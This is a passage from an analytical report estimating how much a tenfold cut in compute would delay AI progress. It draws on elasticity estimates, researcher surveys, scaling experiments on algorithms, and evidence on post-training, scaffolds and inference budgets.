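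Spending data also provide a simpler way to estimate γ. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort to an input equals that input's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute for experiments made up the other two thirds, γ would be 0.67 and a tenfold cut would slow research 4.6-fold. These figures are upper limits, because some of the non-salary spending goes to final training runs and to running AI agents.

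Companies may also misjudge what their inputs are worth. One critic of the approach guesses that doubling Anthropic's researchers would speed up its work 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, although the company spends more on chips than on researchers. Those guesses imply that γ is 0.24 and that a tenfold cut in compute would slow research only 1.7-fold. Part of Anthropic's spending on chips may be in anticipation of future growth, in which case its spending is a poor measure of how useful each chip is to research today.

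### What researchers expect

The survey evidence is thin relative to its influence on forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, used two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median was in the range from 1.2 to 2 times, toward the high end. On Slack, six AI safety researchers answered the same question and also estimated their speed with a tenth of the compute. Their median estimate for the cut was 60 percent of their current speed, with answers ranging from 20 percent to no slowdown.

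Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered that 60 percent to 40 because safety researchers seemed to need less compute than the people in the Twitter poll, who might need less than researchers at frontier companies. The 2.5-fold slowdown in *AI 2027* is therefore a judgement that starts from six answers, which alone imply a 1.7-fold slowdown. The AI Futures Model later used about the same factor.

*Takeoff Forecast* also extends the estimate to a thirtyfold cut, which would leave research at 22 percent of its speed. An exponent of about 0.43 roughly fits both figures. Kokotajlo and Lifland needed the 22 percent figure to estimate what would happen if every researcher thought 30 times faster. These researchers would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own thinking, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast as today (30 × 0.22).

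According to the Slack answers, ten times the compute would speed these researchers up only 1.18-fold, while a tenth of it would slow them 1.7-fold. In a Cobb-Douglas function the speedup and slowdown would be equal, so the gap suggests that labour and compute are complements. With γ at 0.4 and σ at 0.5, for instance, ten times the compute speeds research up 1.6-fold and a tenth of it slows research 4.6-fold. Six people can't establish such a pattern, but it is a reason to distrust estimates of a cut's effect that are based on questions about extra compute, like the one in the Twitter poll.

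Interviews about extra labour suggest that compute matters more. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the nonprofit research group Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The researchers expected compute for experiments to limit the gains from this 900-fold increase in labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey of five people about the same scenario, whose guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times today's, with a geometric mean of about 5. Copies would also waste some labour by repeating each other's work, so the answers do not isolate the effect of scarce compute.

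### When AI agents do the research

The surveys asked about human researchers, who can keep working when they lose chips, whereas AI agents need chips to run. An estimate from a debate about chip export controls covers human researchers and AI agents separately, for a fivefold cut in compute.

With a fixed human staff, the estimate uses an exponent of about 0.5 for compute, so research slows by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.2. The exponent of 0.43 from the *AI 2027* polls gives 2.0, and the final estimate for this case is about 2. Once AI does all the research, the cut also removes four fifths of the researchers. Parallel workers duplicate some of each other's work, so losing four fifths of them slows research less than slowing them all by the same factor would. The estimate therefore uses an exponent of only 0.25 for the number of agents. The two exponents add up to 0.75, which gives a slowdown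 of 5^0.75, or 3.3-fold. The final figure is rounded up to 3.5 because experiments may become scarcer relative to labour after automation, and because agents might have to run more slowly.

Extending the same exponents to a tenfold cut in compute slows research 2.7- to 3.2-fold with human researchers and about sixfold with AI researchers. In the simplified two-year calculation, the delay is about a month and a half longer if research slows sixfold than if it slows 2.5-fold.

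After full automation, substitution would help little, because a company that replaces experiments with more thinking by AI agents needs chips for the thinking too. In the CES function, a tenfold loss of both inputs lowers research effort tenfold whatever the value of σ. The slowdown would be smaller only to the extent that agents duplicate one another's work. Whether experiments and thinking are substitutes or complements therefore matters most while people still do much of the research. Late 2026 lies somewhere between that situation and full automation. A company could also cut some experiments to keep its most useful agents running, or cut some agents to keep experiments running.

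### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Most writing on this subject is about adding AI labour to a fixed stock of chips, as would happen in a software-only intelligence explosion. If labour and compute are complements, extra labour eventually stops helping, and σ and γ in the CES function determine the ceiling on research speed. Epoch AI argued that such bottlenecks could stop an explosion early, and gave the example of an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.7 would limit research to about six times today's speed, even with unlimited superhuman researchers.

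Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this ceiling is implausibly low. Unlimited labour could optimise every part of the software, stop failing experiments early and find much better ideas, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone matched the company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times.

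Forethought also disputes that the number of experiments is fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Forethought concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute barely limits progress until AI labour exceeds the human contribution by several orders of magnitude.

The best reply is that efficiency gains don't let a company run more experiments near the frontier. If a useful test needs 1 percent of a company's compute, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however good its algorithms are. Forethought answers that training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. That is a good answer to the claim that progress needs a constant number of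 large experiments. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a cut, because total compute and the number of researchers both grew quickly throughout that decade, which may have kept progress steady.

Even with Forethought's range for σ, the cut would matter. In the CES function, the maximum research speed is proportional to compute. At a σ of 0.83, unlimited labour could speed research up 32-fold with today's chips but only 3.2-fold with a tenth of them. With the manufacturing estimate, research under the cut could never regain today's speed, however much labour was added. So someone can consistently believe that limited compute wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion early on and that removing 90 percent of compute would slow one down a great deal.

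Whitfill and Wu find that σ determines what an explosion with fixed compute would require. If labour and compute are complements, new ideas must become easier to find as software improves. In that case, even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, an explosion can happen even though ideas get harder to find, as long as the returns to research are high enough.

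In a 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress could keep accelerating without more compute or people if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that the actual figure has been around 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and is rising. Their rough calculation suggests that growth in compute was still helping to sustain the acceleration of AI research in 2026.

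Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip yields. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, which happens in 49 percent of the simulations. How fast efficiency improves accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other factors combined. But the model counts only the compute that runs the AI systems doing the research, and Tadepalli explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. The 49 percent figure is therefore not evidence that research could proceed without those experiments.

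In both Tadepalli's model and Whitfill and Wu's, the condition for an explosion contains no term for the amount of compute, so a smaller stock of chips slows every stage without changing whether progress eventually accelerates. If these models are right, a temporary cut could postpone an explosion but not prevent one.

### From small changes to a tenfold cut

Forethought warns that estimates of σ often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, and that nobody has tested the CES function over several orders of magnitude. Forethought was discussing forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but the warning also applies to a 90 percent cut in compute. Company records are further limited because they cover a decade in which compute almost always grew.

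There are two reasons to expect the last chips removed to matter more than the first. First, a sensible company would drop its least promising experiments first, so a 10 percent cut might slow its research very little, while a 90 percent cut would force it to cancel experiments it badly wanted to run. Second, some experiments give misleading results, or none, below a certain size. Both effects would make the slowdown worse than a constant exponent predicts.

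Adaptation, by contrast, would shorten the delay. Economists tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods, and Forethought cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that producers gradually invent methods suited to whichever input is plentiful. Researchers under a cut could likewise move to theory, better data or smaller experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* leaves out this shift to work that needs less compute, which is part of why Lifland's own forecast has slightly faster progress after full coding automation. Human researchers might need months to reorganise, so adaptation would probably shorten the delay from a two-year cut more than the delay from a one-year cut.

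Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling would help show whether labour and compute are complements. To estimate the effect of a 90 percent cut, a company would have to give some teams a tenth of their usual compute for long enough that they change how they work.

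## Training experiments: which algorithmic gains need large compute

Some algorithms improve models of every size, while others help only in very large training runs. If most progress came from algorithms that work at every size, the cut would slow software progress only by reducing the number of experiments. If most came from algorithms that need scale, developers would also lose some of the benefit of algorithms they already know. Several research teams have studied this by training language models with and without particular improvements.

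### Compute-equivalent gain

An algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for a given result. Researchers use it to measure software efficiency, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If a model needs 10^24 operations to reach a given accuracy with an old method and 5 × 10^23 with a new one, the gain is 2. Researchers usually measure accuracy by pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

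*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a University of Chicago team's tests on a smaller copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The copy had 165 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the original. The team added three common improvements. LayerNorm keeps the signals inside the network at a steady size, RoPE encodes the positions of words, and FlashAttention reorganises a central calculation so that chips spend less time moving data. Together they gave a gain of about 3.5.

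Josephson calls advances like these compute-independent, because they help small models and keep helping as models grow. A compute-dependent advance does little for a small model and may harm it. Multi-query attention, for instance, saves memory. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only when models grew. From the literature, the team estimates that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives a gain of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances.

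That percentage rests mostly on the literature, since the team trained models of only one size and could not test whether a gain grows with model size. The 3.5 is also a little high because it includes FlashAttention, which reduces time on the chips but not the number of operations. The team's figure for RoPE and layer normalisation alone was about 1.7.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate, based on hundreds of published models, that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

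The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove one component of a small transformer, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a modern transformer 21.7 times the efficiency of an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running memory, but the measured advantage was 7.9 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested improvements, the total gain stayed below 100-fold, far less than the estimated 22,000-fold.

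The team then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α determines how fast the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap between them widens with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the curves are extended to about 10^22 operations, the compute of a notable 2023 model, they imply a 352-fold efficiency gain from the move from LSTMs to early transformers.

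A second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. A 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues favoured bigger models, but DeepMind's Chinchilla work of 2022 found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this rebalancing yielded a further 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. The gains from all the changes they reviewed multiply to 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, a decade of algorithmic progress may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the gain from hardware in the same time.

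The study extrapolates its curves about five orders of magnitude past its largest training runs, and the effect of small errors in the exponents grows with that distance. When the team varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total across that range, so that finding is much better supported than the figure of 3,360.

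### Why known algorithms lose value

The same algorithm can help a large developer a lot and a small one hardly at all. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might have a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and of 4 in a run of 10^25.

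A rough estimate from the fitted curves is that a tenfold cut in compute would reduce the transformer's gain over the LSTM by about half. The gain from Chinchilla rebalancing would fall from 3.7 to about 2, according to the same paper's formula.

These losses matter for forecasting how fast software would improve during the cut. Forecasters estimate that rate from years in which training runs kept growing, and part of the improvement they measured came from that growth. That part would disappear with compute held at a tenth. Adding the losses to the cut itself would be a mistake, because nobody would go back to LSTMs, and a transformer trained with a tenth of the compute would still get the full benefit that today's methods provide at that size.

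The size of an algorithmic gain depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues consider a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by about 63 percent a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small in practice, because companies probably compare each new model with a recent one. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, the measured gain is 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms on only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute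 is 2.5. These numbers are invented too. If research continued at full speed after a tenfold cut, better algorithms would make up for the lost compute in 2.5 years at the lower annual gain and 1.9 years at the higher one.

The experiments partly support Davidson. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, the scaling exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. On those curves, cutting compute tenfold would reduce the value of the four improvements by only about a tenth. Gains that depend on scale seem to come from rare, large changes, and a two-year cut might well fall between two of them.

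Better training data may also contribute much more than the experiments above suggest, since both teams held data fixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times more efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency at constant compute rose about 1.9-fold a year. Frontier runs are millions of times larger, so this is weak evidence about them, but it suggests that a developer with few chips can still benefit from better data.

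Even if researchers stopped work, scale-dependent algorithms already in use would become more valuable as training runs kept growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail unless compute is limited as well.

### What researchers can discover with few chips

An algorithm that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to find. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the chips that ran them.

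About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of compute. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 needed hardly any operations because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of those nine needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across machines, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

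However, the compute used per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed hardly any operations. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about a thousand H100s. Some of this growth probably reflects how much compute researchers had more than how much they needed, since people with more chips tend to run larger experiments.

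A thousand H100s would be a small amount of compute for a frontier company even after the cut. A tenth of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about $5 billion, which would rent about 285,000 H100s for the whole year at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Serving customers and training final models would take many of those, but the company could still easily run single experiments of the size in Barnett's catalogue, though it would run fewer of them.

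It is hard to tell from the catalogue how much that would hurt, because the catalogue understates the compute that discovery takes. It includes only successes, so if a team tries twenty ideas and publishes one, it leaves out the compute used on the other nineteen. It also omits most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. That work can take far more compute than the original research, and a company would want it done before using the idea in a big training run.

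The catalogue also covers only published pretraining methods. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, has since taken a growing share of compute, and closed companies may have found their best methods in larger experiments. Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, so half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the gain.

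The catalogue may, however, overstate how much compute these gains needed, because the researchers had plenty and little reason to use it sparingly. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller tests, dropped failures sooner or run experiments for longer on the chips they had.

A public contest is close to a direct test of the eight-chip cap. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, and by April 2026 they had made training 31 times faster. One early record came from Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that developers have since used on very large models. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, METR's analysis of the contest, warns that the published results include only ideas that worked and that training at this size may differ greatly from training at the frontier.

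### Whether the two findings conflict

Barnett measured how much compute it took to discover algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the algorithms help at different scales. The transformer shows how both can be right. Its inventors used a single machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Yet the transformer accounts for 72 percent, measured logarithmically, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct at 2023 scale. It already beat the LSTM in small models, and its advantage grew much larger as developers added compute.

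Chinchilla rebalancing is a less encouraging case for researchers short of chips. The 2020 recipe was wrong partly because it was based on experiments with small models. In that range, it performs almost as well as the Chinchilla recipe, and the difference becomes noticeable only in larger runs. Researchers limited to small experiments could therefore follow a bad recipe for years without noticing. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms may make small models worse and large ones better, so a cautious team testing on small models would discard them.

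Josephson argues that the leading companies avoid most such mistakes by running medium-sized experiments, on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which are large enough to reveal an effect of scale. The cut would still allow those experiments, but it would most restrict the last step, a trial near the size of today's largest models. Developers who skipped that step would sometimes choose the wrong algorithms. They might also discover algorithms during the cut whose full value would appear only once compute returned.

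This evidence suggests that the cut would slow research rather than nearly halt it. It fits forecasters' survey-based estimate of a 2.5-fold loss of research effort better than the nine- or tenfold loss expected if every new algorithm had to be tested at the old frontier scale. But none of these studies tested what happens when a working research group loses chips, so they can't show whether the loss would be twofold or fourfold.

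### How fast software is improving

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. A study by Gundlach and colleagues gives about threefold, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold in 2025. Davidson also mentions rumours of tenfold gains inside companies. The highest figure, 60-fold a year, comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 estimate of "catch-up" progress, which measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

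These numbers measure different things. Catch-up estimates include gains from post-training, and followers can learn from the outputs of better models, which the leader can't do. A 60-fold rate is therefore better evidence of how quickly a capability spreads than of how fast the frontier moves. The estimates near threefold mostly cover pretraining up to 2023 or 2025, and newer data suggest that progress in pretraining has since sped up.

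*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) gives OpenAI's pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*). At the old rate, that improvement would have taken almost seven years.

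The loss reflects compute, data and algorithms, so it can fall seven times as steeply without algorithms improving seven times as fast. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew twelvefold. Over a small range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so a fall seven times as steep would require effective compute to grow 12^7-fold, or about 36 million-fold, a year. That is implausible, and it is much more likely that OpenAI's pretraining had been progressing unusually slowly before 2026.

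OpenAI's history fits that explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forum post, *gw's Shortform* (2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused compute available for scaling. If so, much of the resulting jump depended on large training runs, which the cut would prevent.

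Other measures show a smaller acceleration or none. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic in December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less markedly, and that OpenAI's speedup could be anywhere from fourfold to tenfold, depending on the fit. Two indexes of overall capability show no change in trend at that time. Loss also does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

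### What a faster pace does to the delay

Faster software progress shortens the delay less than one might expect. The table repeats the simplified calculation for a two-year cut. It assumes that compute is otherwise constant and that research effort falls by a factor of 2.5.

| Software growth before the cut | Growth in effective compute over two years, no cut | Growth in effective compute over two years, with the cut | Delay |
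|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 9-fold | 1.4-fold | 21 months |
| 10-fold a year | 100-fold | 2.3-fold | 19.5 months |
| 60-fold a year | 3,600-fold | 7.4-fold | 18 months |

Across the whole range of estimates, the delay varies by only about three months, but the progress developers make during the cut varies much more. At 60-fold a year, two years under the cut would bring as much progress as 22 months did at the threefold pace.

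The result also depends on why software progress has sped up. If AI agents are doing most of the research, research effort could fall by close to the sixfold estimated for full automation. Effective compute in the last row would then grow 2.7-fold instead of 7.4-fold, and the delay would return to 21 months.

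## Existing models: what a tenth of the compute could still add

The T × S calculation counts the benefit of a better algorithm only in the training that uses it. But companies can get more out of models they have already trained. They can train a model further, build better software around it, let it work longer on each question, or use it to teach a smaller and cheaper model. A developer short of chips would turn to these methods early, because it would still have its trained models. Some of these methods need very little compute, but others need so much that models would lose abilities they have today under the cut.

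### The 2023 estimates

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collected published results on methods of this kind and converted each into a compute-equivalent gain. Most gains were above 5, and many were above 20. The one-time compute needed was usually less than 1 percent of what had gone into the original model, but the compute needed to run the improved model varied enormously.

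| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1 percent | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agents that divide up a task and learn from mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
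| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05 percent | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5 percent | Unchanged |

Each figure applies to particular tests, whereas extra training compute improves a model at almost everything. A gain of 20 on arithmetic therefore improves a model much less overall than 20 times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single number. The bigger problem for a forecast is that developers have since adopted these methods. Today's models use tools and reason step by step, so their performance already includes those gains. More recent experiments give a better idea of what gains remain.

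### Further training

Reinforcement learning is now the most important kind of further training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how its benefits grow with compute, mostly on maths problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. For a fixed model and fixed training data, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

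share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When the team fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, the curve closely predicted the second half.

The effect of a tenfold cut depends on how much compute a developer was using relative to M. If B is 1, cutting a training run from ten times M to M reduces its gain from 91 percent of the maximum to 50 percent. Cutting a run from a hundred times M to ten times M reduces its gain only from 99 percent to 91 percent, so a developer whose gains from training had already levelled off would lose little.

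Such a developer would also gain little by continuing unless it changed the method or the data. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling on the model's pass rate from 52 to 61 percent just by doing the calculations in its last layer with higher numerical precision. *RLVE* (2025) tested new data on a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 0.49 percentage points, while 1,100 hours on newly built practice environments raised it by 3.37 points. Improvements like these take ingenuity and many modest experiments, which a company could still run under the cut.

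The original model limits how much further training can improve it. In experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. In the same experiments, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a fixed amount to the score, though according to the paper only very long runs can show where the ceiling is. A developer stuck with its old base model could therefore go on improving it, but each further gain of the same size would take ten times as much compute as the last.

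Further training also takes more compute than it did in 2023. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. At that scale, the cut would restrict post-training as well as pretraining.

Less advanced models have more room to improve. The average score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 between two versions even though its developers left most of the pretraining unchanged, according to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* in the newsletter Interconnects. Frontier companies work much harder on post-training before a release, so their models probably have less to gain from more of it.

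### Better scaffolding

A scaffold gives a model tools, instructions and a way to manage its memory. The choice of scaffold mattered a great deal for older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6 to 53.6 percent, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores range only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent, and a scaffold of about a hundred lines of code comes within a point of the best.

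In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models under several scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and found even smaller differences. The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the model explained 2.7 percent. Most of the rest came from the tasks and chance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also reports tests in which a single model kept its abilities across eight scaffold configurations.

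The same model's score can still differ widely between scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a scaffold built for coding and 34 percent with a general-purpose one. That mostly shows how much a poorly matched scaffold can lower a score. A similar effect can make training look more beneficial than it is. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites experiments in which reinforcement learning improved a model's score by 22.6 points in another company's scaffold, but by 0.6 points in its own.

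Scaffolds still make a big difference to cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another, with almost the same success rate. *Finding the Right Fit* cites differences of up to 40-fold. Under the cut, a company that halved its token use per task could run twice as many agents on the same chips.

These comparisons all use existing scaffolds, mostly on coding tasks. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that simple additions bring smaller gains as models improve, but elaborate systems of many agents and tools may bring larger ones. Their examples include Big Sleep, Google's system for finding security flaws, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. So the narrow spread on coding tests doesn't rule out a large gain from a new kind of system.

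### Effect on the delay

Suppose that further training and better scaffolds double the effective compute of existing models over two years, with or without the cut. In the worked example with tenfold yearly software growth, a developer under the cut would end the two years with 4.7 times its initial effective compute instead of 2.3 times, and one without the cut would end with 200 times instead of 100. The delay would shrink from 19.5 months to 17, or to about 14.5 if the gain were fivefold.

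A twofold gain is easier to defend than a fivefold one, because scaffolds now add little on the tasks researchers have measured and reinforcement learning depends on the quality of the base model. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a frontier company could improve its best model in two years without training a new base model.

### Longer reasoning

Models often do better when they can use more tokens on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They gave six models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, let them submit answers repeatedly, and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests.

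| Benchmark | Increase in tokens per attempt | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

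The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software engineering came from raising budgets that were already large. Tokens mattered more at lower budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. A company that gave each task a tenth of its usual tokens would lose gains of that sort, though it would lose almost nothing on HealthBench.

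The cut would reduce performance most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. It also estimated that the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks with 80 percent reliability up to a length of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales, cutting 50 million tokens to 5 million would shorten the maximum task length from 14 hours to about 3. That length had been doubling every 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, so the loss would equal about ten months of progress.

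A company could avoid that loss by attempting a tenth as many tasks and giving each its full budget. It would probably drop parallel attempts first. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four agent systems for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up chip code. They rated the solutions the way chess players are rated, by how often one beats another. Making ten times as many independent attempts adds 400 points, which means the best solution from the larger set beats the best from the smaller set ten times out of eleven. Within a session, agents at first improved faster than independent attempts would have, because they could build on their own work, but later fell behind.

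The best plan was therefore to run each session until its progress slowed, then use any remaining tokens on a new one. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions worked better than using them on one long session or ten short ones. With only 10 million tokens, a single session would make more sense. The last few parallel attempts usually add the least, so a tenfold cut in tokens could reduce useful results by less than tenfold.

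In programming contests, the strongest human competitors kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people, unlike these agents, keep learning from a problem while they work on it. If researchers found a way for models to do the same, existing models might improve much more during a cut than one would expect from these figures.

### Cheaper models

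Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which lets a company do routine work with fewer chips. Companies behind the frontier can also use it to copy leading models. Distillation is one reason AI has become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the fall at about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

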